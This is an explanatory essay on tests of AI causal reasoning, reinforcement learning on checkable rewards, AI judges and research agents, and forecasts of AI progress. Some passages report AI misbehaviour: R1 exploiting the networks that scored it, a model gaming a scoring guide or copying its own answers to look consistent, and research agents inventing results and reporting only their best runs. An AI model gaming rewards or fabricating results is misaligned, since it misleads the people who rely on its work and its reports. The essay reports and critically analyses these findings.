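In each episode, their network was given a set of variables linked by a different hidden causal graph. It could first set variables and see how the others responded, and then it received a goal, such as making one variable as large as possible. During training, the network never acted and only learned to predict an expert's next action in recorded episodes. The group left out of the recordings every graph in which one particular variable affected another, then tested the network on graphs where reaching the goal depended on that link. The network experimented, found the link and used it, and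 came close to the best possible result. Simple rules based on correlation did worse. A large language model could also pick up a strategy for experimenting from a few examples in its prompt, if the examples included explanations.

This result is good evidence against the claim that passive training can only teach a network to repeat its data, because the network found a causal link that its training data did not contain. It doesn't contradict the hierarchy theorem, since the network collected interventional evidence during the test. The recordings it trained on also came from an expert that already knew how to experiment. For language models, the equivalent of those recordings would be the many descriptions of experiments in scientific papers and textbooks, which are messier and usually leave out failed attempts.

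### What coping with change requires

In 2024, Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt, also at Google DeepMind, asked what an agent must have learned if it copes well with changed conditions, however it was trained.

Their theorem has demanding conditions. The agent gets a description of each change and must choose a near-optimal action. It must do this for a very large family of changes, including mixtures in which one change happens with some probability and another happens otherwise. The best action must depend on the circumstances, because otherwise the agent could follow one fixed rule and learn nothing. In the version they proved, the agent's action may affect its reward but not the variables on which the reward depends. Under these conditions, for almost all environments, an outsider can reconstruct an approximate causal model of the relevant variables from the agent's choices alone. The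 model becomes more accurate as the agent gets closer to optimal.

A small case shows how this can work. Suppose an agent bets on whether a patient will recover and wins 1 if it is right. We tell it that with probability q the hospital will treat everyone, and that otherwise something will prevent all recoveries. In the first hospital story, 70% of patients recover if everyone gets the drug, so the chance of a recovery is 0.7q. The best bet changes from "no" to "yes" at

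0.7q = 0.5, so q ≈ 0.714

An outsider who varies q and sees the agent switch at 0.714 can calculate 0.5/0.714 = 0.70, which is P(recovery | do(drug)). An agent that had learned only the 58% in the records would switch at 0.86 and make poor bets when q is between 0.714 and 0.86. If the agent's expected winnings can fall short of the best possible by up to 0.05, it might switch anywhere from 0.68 to 0.75, and the outsider's estimate would be between 0.67 and 0.74.

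The theorem is a strong argument that an agent needs causal knowledge to cope with change in general. It doesn't explain how the agent acquires that knowledge or imply that a network stores anything resembling a graph. It also doesn't show that existing language models have causal models, because nobody has shown that any of them stays near-optimal under such a wide range of changes. Together with the hierarchy theorem, it suggests that a robust agent must have learned from something richer than plain observation, such as experiments, reports of experiments, or assumptions its designers supplied. Bengio can cite this in favour of designing causal structure into learning, while supporters of scaling can reply that training on enough variety should produce the structure anyway.

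### Recalling known causes

Tests can help show whether real models have causal understanding, but different tests measure different abilities. Some measure whether a model can recall a known cause, such as smoking for lung cancer. Others measure whether it can compute with a causal model it is given, for example by working out that the drug adds ten points once it is told that severity came first. Still others require it to discover causes from new data, which includes deciding what to measure and which experiments to run.

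Models are best at recall. Zhao and colleagues report that models are highly accurate when they read a few sentences and pick the more plausible cause or effect. Models also do very well on CRASS, a test in which each item gives one premise and asks what would have happened without it. Their scores drop sharply when they have to judge how strongly each of several events in a long text contributed to an outcome.

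*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious test, though it still depends mostly on what a model already knows. The test consists of 220 open questions, such as what would have happened if smartphones had never caught on. These questions have no single right answer, so another language model graded the explanations in two ways. It split each answer into claims and checked whether the text supported each causal link between them, and it scored the answer against criteria written for that question. GPT-5.5 came first of six models with 64.6 out of 100, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.1, and GLM-5.1 came last with 52.0.

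One question is what would have happened if the United States had used women as combat pilots in the Second World War. In a model's answer, they would have eased pilot shortages without changing the outcome, and the larger effect would have been on women's status after the war. The answer scored 5 out of 10 on the criteria, although it seems sensible. Most of the lost marks were for not explaining what earlier change in American society could have made the policy possible, and others were for not mentioning the Soviet Union's women pilots.

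Those are fair criticisms of a history essay. But the prompt only asked the model to answer "carefully and directly", and a good historian given the same instruction might have left out the same things. The grader was also instructed to reject a causal link by default and to choose the lower score when in doubt. So 64.6 isn't the percentage of questions GPT-5.5 got right, and the score alone isn't enough to support the subtitle's claim that counterfactual reasoning has broken down.

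Among weak answers, those scoring below 60, the most common fault in every model was a gap between a cause and its supposed consequence. The fault most specific to counterfactuals is drifting from the premise, for example by returning to what really happened. It affected 14.5% of GPT-5.5's weak answers, compared with 30% to 39% for the other five models. A prompt that asked for structured causal reasoning raised GPT-5.5's overall score slightly, to 67.3. The rankings stayed the same when a Claude model did the grading, so they don't seem to depend on OpenAI's grader favouring OpenAI's model.

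### Computing with a given causal model

CLadder, one of the early tests of this ability, was published in 2023 by Zhijing Jin and colleagues. It contains about 10,000 yes-or-no questions at all three of Pearl's levels. Each question describes a causal graph as a short story and supplies the probabilities, as in the drug example. Some stories contradict common sense so that recall won't help. GPT-4 got about 62% right, compared with about 50% for guessing. Prompting it to write down the graph, identify the type of question and then calculate the answer raised its score to about 70%.

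A second test from the same year, Corr2Cause, has no story. It lists which variables correlate and asks whether a causal claim follows. For example, suppose A and C each correlate with B but not with each other, and no other variables are involved. Then B must be an effect of both. If B caused them, or if the three formed a chain, A and C would normally correlate too. GPT-4 had an F1 score of about 29%, not far above random guessing at about 20%. F1 combines the share of valid claims that a model finds with the share of its accepted claims that are valid. Smaller models trained on such problems reached about 95%, but their scores fell sharply when the researchers reworded the questions or renamed the variables, as we would expect if the parrot argument is right.

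Those scores are for models that are now three years old. More recently, researchers have looked for ways to test or train the ability without people writing the answers.

Lin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Better Think Thrice*, use the fact that undoing a change should restore the original answer. The model answers a question, invents a change to it and answers again, then reverses the change and answers a third time. If the first and third answers agree, the model has what they call double counterfactual consistency. In one problem, a woman has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals, 9 stacking rings and some bouncy balls, which makes 62 toys in all. How many balls are there? Microsoft's Phi-4 went wrong at the last step:

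| | What Phi-4 assumed | Its answer | Answer it should have reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original question | 62 toys in total | 62 − 48 = 14 | 14 |
| After the change | 70 toys in total | 70 − 48 = 22 | 22 |
| After undoing the change | 62 toys, but only 6 stuffed animals | 62 − 46 = 16 | 14 |

Phi-4's subtraction is right every time. It failed because the task was to reverse only one change, but when it put the total back to 62, it also made up a mistake in the count of stuffed animals.

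The test is easy to run because it needs no answer key, but a model's answers can agree and still be wrong. A small Llama model, which the group had deliberately trained for too long on this measure, treated 55 as larger than 63 and gave a wrong answer of 55. It later gave 55 again, so the test counted it as consistent. All three answers normally appear in the same text, so a model can copy the first one.

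On school mathematics, most of the six small models were right more often than they were consistent. Lin and colleagues take this as a sign of memorisation, but it could also be because the consistency test is harder, since a model has to invent a change, reverse it and solve the problem again without error. On short Python programs, the models were generally more consistent than accurate. Resampling until the first and third answers agreed took about four attempts on average and usually improved results on altered mathematics problems, although Qwen models sometimes did worse because the worked examples in the prompt disrupted their usual reasoning. Lin and colleagues didn't test any leading commercial models.

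### Training on causal simulators

If the difficulty is a shortage of causal questions with known answers, a computer can generate more. In *CauSim*, Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar (2026) have a language model write small causal systems as Python programs, adding one variable at a time and checking that the program still runs. Because the program specifies every mechanism, running it gives the answer to any question about an intervention.

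Counterfactuals take more work. Suppose a program sets a tumour's size to 10 plus a hidden growth factor, minus 4 if the patient takes a drug. If an untreated patient has a tumour of size 13, how large would it have been with the drug? The model first has to infer that the hidden factor is 3, then keep it at 3 and apply the drug's effect, which gives 10 + 3 − 4 = 9.

The training resembles R1's in that it needs only an automatic check of the answer. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, attempts questions about systems with two variables. A program discards the wrong attempts, and the model trains on the correct ones before moving on to systems with four, six and eight variables. The variables have meaningless four-letter names so that the model can't rely on what it knows. The final test used new systems with up to ten variables:

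| Model | Nonsense names | Medical names |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B before training | 14.7% | 18.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after training | 39.2% | 31.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 22.5% | 28.9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 44.7% | 60.9% |

The gain carried over to medical systems and to descriptions in ordinary language, neither of which was part of the training. Increasing the difficulty gradually worked better than training only on easy or only on hard systems. A 7-billion-parameter model improved about as much on systems it wrote itself as on systems written by GPT-5. These results are good evidence that a model can learn some causal calculation from checkable rewards, without an architecture designed for it.

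GPT-5.5's score may reflect slips in a long calculation more than confusion about what an intervention is. The score looks poor for a task in which the model receives every mechanism, but one wrong value makes the whole answer wrong. If a model got each variable right 85% of the time, independently, its average score over systems of one to ten variables would be about 45%. A model with a code interpreter could also answer the intervention questions by changing one line of the program and running it.

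All the untrained models in the table did better with medical names. Familiar content may have helped them, as it did with syllogisms, or the medical systems may have had simpler mechanisms. When several hidden conditions fit the model's observations, the marking leniently accepts an answer that matches any of them. The test therefore doesn't check whether a model can recognize when a counterfactual question has no single answer, which was the difficulty with the two hospitals whose trials looked the same.

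### Discovering causes by experiment

In the most demanding of the 2026 tests, the model must work out for itself what the causes are and what to ask about them. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) simulates production systems, such as greenhouses, data centres and hospital wards, in which something has gone wrong. The model can measure up to 26 signals and adjust about 25 controls. It can run up to 15 experiments, each on 400 simulated units, to find the cause and recommend a fix.

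In one greenhouse, the yield has dropped because irrigation runs about 12 times a day when the best setting is nearly 26. This locks up nutrients and damages the leaves. Canopy temperature and soil moisture also correlate with yield, but only because both vary with planting date. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause. Resetting the irrigation raises the yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre a week.

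The names are realistic, but the simulator assigns the causal roles at random, so irrigation might be irrelevant in the next greenhouse. Recall therefore doesn't help. A model passes if its fix achieves at least 90% of the best fix's improvement and its explanation of the cause is largely correct. Over three runs on 54 systems, GPT-6 Astra passed 43% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 17%. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and all the models with downloadable weights passed less than 4% of the time.

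Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. These are the percentages from each model's first run:

| Model | Tested a real cause on its own | Tested it in the helpful direction | Ran a fix that works | Recommended one | Also explained the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
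| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Astra and Sol nearly always found a control that mattered. Their failures mostly came later, when they had the wrong dose or had missed a second control. Claude more often failed to test in the right direction, which matters because the passive records can make a helpful change look harmful.

Gemini's result shows how different this is from answering a causal question someone else has posed. In a companion test, the question names the effect or decision, and the model requests data to settle it. Gemini answered up to 90% of the harder questions correctly, and nine of 17 models scored at least 96% on simple yes-or-no questions. Astra did worse on the harder questions, scoring between 41% and 77% depending on the program that organised its work. It had only four turns per question, and some of these programs used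 them up quickly.

With the same number of experiments, a short script found a working fix in 51% of the systems, against 53% for Astra. The script ranks the controls by how strongly they correlate with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions, and then searches for the best dose. Astra saw only its latest result and its own notes, while the script kept all the data. When Astra was given the full history, its rate of working fixes rose from 50% in its first run to 65%, and its pass rate from 41% to 56%. As with the ARC-AGI-3 games, part of what looked like weak reasoning was poor record-keeping. Astra also explained causes much better than the script.

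Astra fixed 6% of the systems with two independent causes, and no model did better. Fixing one cause brings a visible improvement, which may be why the models rarely looked for the other. They did just as badly when a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another. Claude found exactly the right policy for the subgroups in three cases, but it missed a second cause each time.

The scores are also noisy. Sol passed 43%, 22% and 31% of the same 54 systems in its three runs. The simulated systems leave out much of what makes real investigations hard, including faulty measurements and effects that develop over time. Models also can't draw on background knowledge in these systems, whereas a working scientist's knowledge of greenhouses normally helps to find out what is wrong with one. InterveneBench, which Shaojie Shi and colleagues introduced in March 2026, addresses some of these gaps by testing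 how models reason about interventions and design studies in real social systems.

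## Does trained reasoning carry over to tasks without checkable answers?

A program can measure whether a model's fix raised the yield in the greenhouse simulation, but not whether a legal strategy was wise or a research question was worth asking. Reasoning models have improved fastest at mathematics and programming, where training can reward correct answers automatically. If what they learn there carries over, Astra's results in mathematics are a good guide to what we can soon expect in other fields. If it doesn't, each field will need its own source of rewards, and progress could take much longer.

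Poor scores in fields without checkable answers don't settle whether trained reasoning carries over, because models can evidently also fail at difficult work that a program can check. On Snorkel AI's leaderboard, the best agent, Astra, passes only 15.8% of 101 financial-modelling tasks written by experts. The best score is similar, at 16.6%, on the same company's test of code changes to open-source software, a field where automatic tests are common.

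### Whether training adds abilities

R1's training could reinforce only answers that the model already produced some of the time. It might have taught the model new ways to reason, or just made it use its best existing ones more often. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

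pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶ ≈ 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Someone who saw only one attempt would probably conclude that the model couldn't solve the problem.

Training can improve a model on single attempts and still reduce the range of problems it can solve. Suppose a test has two problems:

| | Problem A, per attempt | Problem B, per attempt | Average with 1 attempt | Average with 256 attempts |
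|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 80% | 0% | 40% | 50% |

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about pictures when they compared models with 7 to 32 billion parameters before and after reinforcement learning. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. In one training run, accuracy on single attempts rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

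Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the result. The original model solved 25 of the hardest school mathematics problems and produced at least one sound chain of reasoning for 24 of them. Training a small model to imitate R1's written solutions did raise its scores at every k, so it could learn more than reinforcement learning had taught it.

This finding is less discouraging than it sounds, because where no checker can pick out the right answer, raising a model's success rate from 2% to 60% is about as useful as giving it a new ability. A client with 256 conflicting legal opinions, for example, isn't much better off than a client with none. The dispute matters more for how far such training can go, because a model that only becomes more reliable at what it already does occasionally will eventually stop improving.

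### Longer and harder training

Some later results are consistent with those of Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got wrong before training and right afterwards. The untrained model solved all 29 within 64 attempts. The paper also found that short training mostly taught correct formatting, but 2,000 further steps raised accuracy from 30.0% to 40.8%, which it describes as a modest real gain.

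*KARL* (2026) claims more for a search agent, which did better with two attempts after training than with 16 before. But Yue and colleagues' original models often needed tens or hundreds of attempts to match the trained ones, so 16 may be too few to show whether the original agent could catch up. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) allowed 256 attempts. It found that training led to solutions for some previously unsolved problems but lost solutions to a larger number, so the overall score hid the gains. Some of those gains could be luck, because a model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256, and might succeed in another 256 without any training.

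Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025), in *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, trained tiny models from scratch on artificial arithmetic stories to control what the models already knew. The initial training covered problems with 2 to 10 operations. Reinforcement learning improved single attempts on these problems but not pass@128 (success in at least one of 128 attempts). Reinforcement learning on problems with 11 to 14 operations, which the models could solve occasionally, raised pass@128 on those problems and on ones with 15 to 20. Training on problems far beyond the models' level didn't help in the same way. An answer counted only if every step was right, so lucky guesses don't explain these gains.

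*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) shows why problems can be too hard for a model to learn from. Suppose a model can add 3 to a number and can double a number, but never does one after the other. If training rewards only the final result of doing both, the model never earns a reward. In experiments with three small models, reinforcement learning could fail in this way even when a model had mastered every separate step. A modest amount of training on worked combinations was enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

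The conflicting results therefore seem to come largely from different starting points. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, got both results with one model, Qwen3-14B. Training on mathematics raised its pass@1024 from 34% to 51% on BoxNet, a puzzle it had rarely solved, but reduced its coverage of the 2024 AIME problems even though its single-attempt accuracy improved. They also prove that coverage can widen without the model learning a new strategy, because training may make a very rare strategy common enough to appear within 1,024 attempts.

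*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (2026) uses a stricter standard: an ability is new only if the original model would fail with unlimited attempts. No experiment can establish this directly. A model with a one in 100,000 chance of success per attempt would fail all of 1,024 attempts about 99% of the time. Whether training can keep extending what a model can do matters more for predicting progress. Zhang and colleagues recommend retesting a model as it improves and moving on to problems that have just come within reach. Their evidence comes from tiny models, so it is unclear how far this would take a large one.

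### From mathematics to other subjects

The gain on BoxNet is also an example of transfer, because BoxNet isn't a mathematics problem. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) tested transfer more broadly by training two versions of Qwen3-14B on mathematics, one to imitate another model's written solutions and the other with rewards for correct answers. The rewarded version scored 17.1 points higher than the imitation-trained version on a programming test and 1.8 points higher on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. It also beat the original model on nearly all the tests that didn't require reasoning, while the imitation-trained version stagnated or got worse.

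Cheng and colleagues got a less encouraging result with mathematics problems from the same collection. Qwen and Google's Gemma both improved at mathematics, but on many other tests their scores moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 programming problems helped Qwen with programming but not with everything else. On the hardest GPQA questions, the version of Qwen trained by imitation beat the versions trained with rewards. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on mathematics harms other skills less than imitation does, but that the gains outside mathematics are limited.

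Cheng and colleagues think training changes which strategies a model tends to use. One programming problem required finding places where two patterns occur close together. The original Qwen compared the occurrences pair by pair in all 16 attempts. After training on mathematics alone, it used binary search, which repeatedly halves the list being searched, in 11 of 16. Such a change helps with new tasks that suit the same strategy, but makes the model worse at tasks that need a strategy made less likely by training on mathematics.

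Zhang and colleagues also studied transfer between settings, such as from stories about zoos to stories about schools. Half the problems in the reinforcement learning stage came from the second setting, and the models earned rewards for solving them. Reinforcement learning worked in the second setting, even on the hardest problems, if at least 1% of the initial training data came from it, but failed with 0.1%. The experiment shows that a little prior exposure is enough if rewards are available. Language models have read a lot about fields like law, but in much of law such rewards aren't available.

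The tests with Qwen and Gemma are similarly limited, because researchers could check the answers. They measure transfer to subjects absent from training, which may be easier than transfer to work that nobody can check reliably.

### Scoring guides and model judges

Engineers can also try to directly reward good answers in other fields. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes how to do this with a written scoring guide for each question. A language model usually decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is the weighted share of criteria met. A checkable reward is the special case with only one criterion, whether the answer is correct.

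For the question of whether the hospital should give its drug to everyone, a guide might look like this:

| Criterion | Weight | Careful answer | Hasty answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks whether severity came before treatment | 5 | Yes | No |
| Compares recovery within each group | 3 | Yes | Yes |
| Gives definite advice | 2 | No | Yes |
| Reward | | 0.8 | 0.5 |

In this example, the guide gives the better answer the higher score. But a model could learn to ask about severity in passing and still recommend the drug, and a judge that checks only for the question would give that answer 1.0.

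*From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, reports that combining scoring guides with checkable rewards worked better than using either alone. Guides can also penalise bad steps in mathematics that a check of the final answer would miss. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) mentions expert-written guides for professional reasoning and for replicating research. *Escaping the Verifier* (2025) instead trains models to reason by using demonstrations, which are available in many fields that lack automatic checks.

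The weak point in training on tasks without checkable answers is the model that judges the answers. R1 learned to exploit the networks that scored its answers, and language models are still unreliable at judging difficult work. The AI Scientist, a system that carries out and writes up machine learning research, includes an automated reviewer. According to The Brighter Side of News' *The AI Scientist takes a big step toward end-to-end automation*, this reviewer was 69% accurate at predicting conference decisions, and 66% on papers too recent to have been in its training data. These figures weight accepted and rejected papers equally, so guessing would score 50%. If one paper in ten is good, and the reviewer is right about 69% of the good papers and 69% of the bad ones, only about 20% of the papers it accepts will be good.

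A judge that reads only the finished paper can also miss misconduct. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* reports that Nihar Shah of Carnegie Mellon University and his colleagues found that two research agents, one of them a version of the AI Scientist, invented results when experiments went badly. The agents also repeated experiments and reported only the best outcome. Training that rewarded impressive papers could encourage both behaviors.

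### Research questions without an answer key

Many forecasts of very rapid progress assume that AI will soon do AI research. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when a model's input data have shifted away from its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to pay for the model, and further credit for experiments. Researchers who wrote the original papers graded the results 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections.

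The agents did almost all the engineering themselves. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashed machines and ran hundreds of experiments, and people had to fix only one software bug. The agents' first hypotheses resembled those of the human researchers, but they soon dropped the ambitious ones after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent studying personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent ruled out six approaches within 14 hours and argued that no detector of the kind could exist, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

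AI reviewers pointed out many of the same faults. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that if models can judge research better than they can do it, their judgments might serve as a training reward. But they acknowledge that a reviewer that rejected everything would have been right about both papers.

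The agents' poor choice of experiments fits the idea that they succeeded at the parts of research that training can check and failed at the rest, but other failures had nothing to do with whether a check was possible. Both papers exceeded the conference's nine-page limit, and neither agent spent half its model budget. When GPT-5.6 Sol repeated the second study with different software, it spent all $3,000 in just over two days and produced a paper with many of the same faults. These agents also seem to have had trouble managing a long project.

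Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers knew they were grading AI-written work. The core team discloses that some of its members think runaway self-improvement is unlikely soon. The team ran its experiments before Astra, and it couldn't test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 model either, because Anthropic had limited that model's research abilities.

Du and Chung (2026), in *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, offer evidence that organising agents differently helps with open-ended research. In their system, Station, six agents choose their own directions and publish findings to one another. A supervising agent makes them stick to a proposal for a set period, and they reassess their work every 50 rounds. Given the questions behind three published papers but not the findings, Station rediscovered 62.7% of the findings on average, compared with 14% to 21% for two other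 systems. On one task, removing the supervisor and the reassessments reduced the share of findings rediscovered from 75.8% to 57.9%.

The models might have been trained on some of these findings, but this is unlikely to explain the gap because the competing systems used some of the same models. Station's result is compatible with the two rejections. Rediscovering items on a list doesn't require deciding which would make a good paper, and people had supplied the questions and the experimental equipment. Du and Chung also report that the agents spent considerable effort on directions that human researchers find uninteresting.

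In a larger trial, agents chose their own questions within broad themes. From August to November 2026, 936 agents from 35 laboratories each led a study and discussed it with the others. iXBT's *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026) reports that AI judges gave the agents' papers 9.02 out of 10 for experimental rigour, against 7.00 for comparable human papers. For novelty, the agents' papers scored 7.05 and the human papers 7.45. The gap in novelty looks much larger in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work*, which reports that 89% of the human papers introduced a new method, concept or problem, compared with 20% of the agents' papers.

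The high scores for rigour should be treated with caution. Kiến Thức's *Gần 1.000 AI cùng nghiên cứu khoa học, kết quả bất ngờ* (2026) reports that when the organisers ran code and checked data to follow up important criticisms, the main conclusion was reversed in 77 of 156 cases. The results in Fujimura's *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) are hard to interpret for the same reason. An agent chose its own question and finished a paper in all five runs, and AI reviewers rated the papers at or near the standard of a conference workshop, but they read only the text.

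AI companies report faster progress on their own research. According to Kirgis and colleagues, OpenAI said in July 2026 that GPT-5.6 Sol had helped with the later training of a smaller model and saved its researchers several weeks, although the smaller model's 81-page system card doesn't mention this. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites Claude's rising success rate in open-ended coding sessions as evidence of self-improvement. A language model judged those sessions, so the figure depends on how well that model recognises success.

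Both companies could be right even if agents can't yet write a good research paper. An agent training a small model can use test scores to see whether a change helped, and much of a coding session consists of getting programs to run. Agents have also beaten human experts at speeding up the training of small language models, where progress can also be measured. How much agents could speed up AI research depends on how much of it consists of tasks like these, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know.

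## Obstacles known and not yet seen

If agents took over most of AI research, they could still run into a problem that nobody has noticed yet. An imagined sceptic raises this worry in Bengio's 2023 FAQ. The sceptic asks why this time would be different, since researchers often think they are close to the top of the mountain, then reach it and find "another mountain" that they could not see before.

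Bengio replies that this is "very true", and he thinks it is very difficult to know whether a major obstacle to superhuman AI exists. But billions of dollars were going into closing the known gaps, progress had already surprised him, and the possible harm was enormous. He therefore recommends "agnostic prudence", which means not relying on the obstacle to be there. This is a good reason to prepare early, but it doesn't make a hidden obstacle any less likely, so it helps little in estimating a date.

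In 2016 he had stressed the opposite risk. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, an interview with Will Knight, he said that "people underestimate how much more science needs to be done" and dismissed the story in which someone in a garage has an amazing idea and AI follows.

In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* (2021), the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell offers one explanation for the underestimate. When a machine does something impressive in a narrow area, she argues, people assume the whole field is that much closer to general intelligence. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus called this the first-step fallacy. His brother Stuart, an engineer, compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. Mitchell's many examples of the resulting optimism include Herbert Simon's 1960 prediction that within twenty years machines would do any work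 a man can do, and several car makers' promises of self-driving cars for 2020.

The monkey joke works because we already know that trees don't grow as high as the moon. Nobody has shown that neural networks have a comparable limit. GPT-3, which is on Mitchell's list of overpraised first steps, is a predecessor of the models that now prove theorems. Mitchell is right that an impressive result is weak evidence that the goal is near, but that isn't evidence that the goal is far away.

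### What hidden obstacles do to an estimate

A small calculation shows how much depends on them. It uses invented numbers, not estimates by Bengio or anyone else. Say that researchers need 3 years to overcome the obstacle they can see. Each time they overcome one, there is a probability q that another appears, and each further obstacle takes 4 years. The chance of at least one further obstacle is q, the chance of at least two is q², and so on. The expected number is therefore

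q + q² + q³ + … = q/(1 − q)

and the expected total time in years is

3 + 4q/(1 − q)

This gives 3 years if q is 0, 7 years if q is 0.5, and 19 years if q is 0.8. Nobody knows how to measure q, and a moderate disagreement about it can change the estimate by more than a decade.

The time needed also varies widely around these averages. If q is 0.5, the work has a 50% chance of ending after 3 years and a 12.5% chance of taking 15 or more. If q is 0.8, it still has a 20% chance of ending after 3 years, but about a 33% chance of taking at least 23. So someone who says "a few years, or perhaps decades" may have a quite definite opinion about hidden obstacles.

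The formula assumes that people work on one obstacle at a time and never get faster. But different groups can work in parallel, so they might have done half the work on each further obstacle by the time it starts to hold everyone up. AI might also speed up research, so that one further obstacle takes 4 years, the next takes 2, and the one after that takes 1.

| q | One at a time | Half the work done in advance | Each further obstacle takes half as long as the last |
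|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 years | 3 years | 3 years |
| 0.5 | 7 years | 5 years | 5.7 years |
| 0.8 | 19 years | 11 years | 8.3 years |

At the accelerating pace in the last column, even an endless series of obstacles would take only 3 + 4 + 2 + 1 + … = 11 years to overcome, but the pace would have to keep doubling without limit.

METR, a Berkeley non-profit that tests what AI models can do, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. It estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (The Indian Express, *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that the growth estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how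 the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 if models from other companies are included.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI's share falls below half once one counts the growth in computing power for experiments. He uses a model in which

rate of progress ∝ (research labour)^0.55 × (computation for experiments)^0.45

If computation stays fixed, labour has to grow about 3.5-fold to double the pace, 12-fold to quadruple it and 44-fold to raise it eightfold. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that AI made them about 12 times as productive. On this model, that would quadruple the pace, but METR considered the answers very weak evidence and measured a pace well below that. If the model is right, AI labour alone would have trouble keeping up the pace in the last column of the table for long.

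METR also looked for bottlenecks in algorithms, computation and data, and saw none that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it is not confident of this, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the work, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The finding also wouldn't persuade Bengio's sceptic, who would expect researchers to see a clear path just before they reach the top.

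### Learning after deployment

After reasoning models resolved much of the 2019 complaint, people paid more attention to other gaps. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has said that today's systems lack continual learning, long-term planning and consistency, and that one or two more breakthroughs may be needed. Researchers had known about all three gaps for decades. This matters for the calculation above because researchers can start work early on obstacles they already know about.

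Continual learning means a system keeps learning from its work after release. A language model's connection strengths normally stop changing when training ends. It can use the information in a conversation, but the next conversation starts with the same network. Andrej Karpathy, who worked at OpenAI and led Tesla's self-driving software, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that agents couldn't yet do an employee's job, partly because you can't just tell them something and expect them to remember it.

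If engineers continue training a network only on recent corrections, they may damage unrelated abilities because all of the network's skills share the same connections. This problem is known as catastrophic forgetting. Mixing in old examples helps, but then even a small update requires a lot of computation. A company would also have to do this separately for every customer that wants its corrections kept private.

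METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares models with people who are skilled but new to the task, like freelancers or new employees. Most real work, though, depends on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. A new employee picks up that knowledge over several months, whereas a model needs a person or program to supply it each time.

Better record-keeping can supply part of continual learning, as it did for Astra in the ARC-AGI-3 games, and frequent retraining can supply another part. Anthropic completed training runs for three unreleased models between July and October 2026, so a lesson that many users need could enter a new model within months. Neither method obviously helps with skills that people acquire through practice and can't write down. It is unclear how much office work depends on such skills, and therefore whether continual learning is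 a major obstacle or a long list of engineering jobs.

### How much data a skill takes

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks the deeper problem is that models generalise much worse than people. In November 2025 he gave Patel the example of two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours and learns every technique, while the other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. He expects the second student to have the better career, and thinks models are more like the first.

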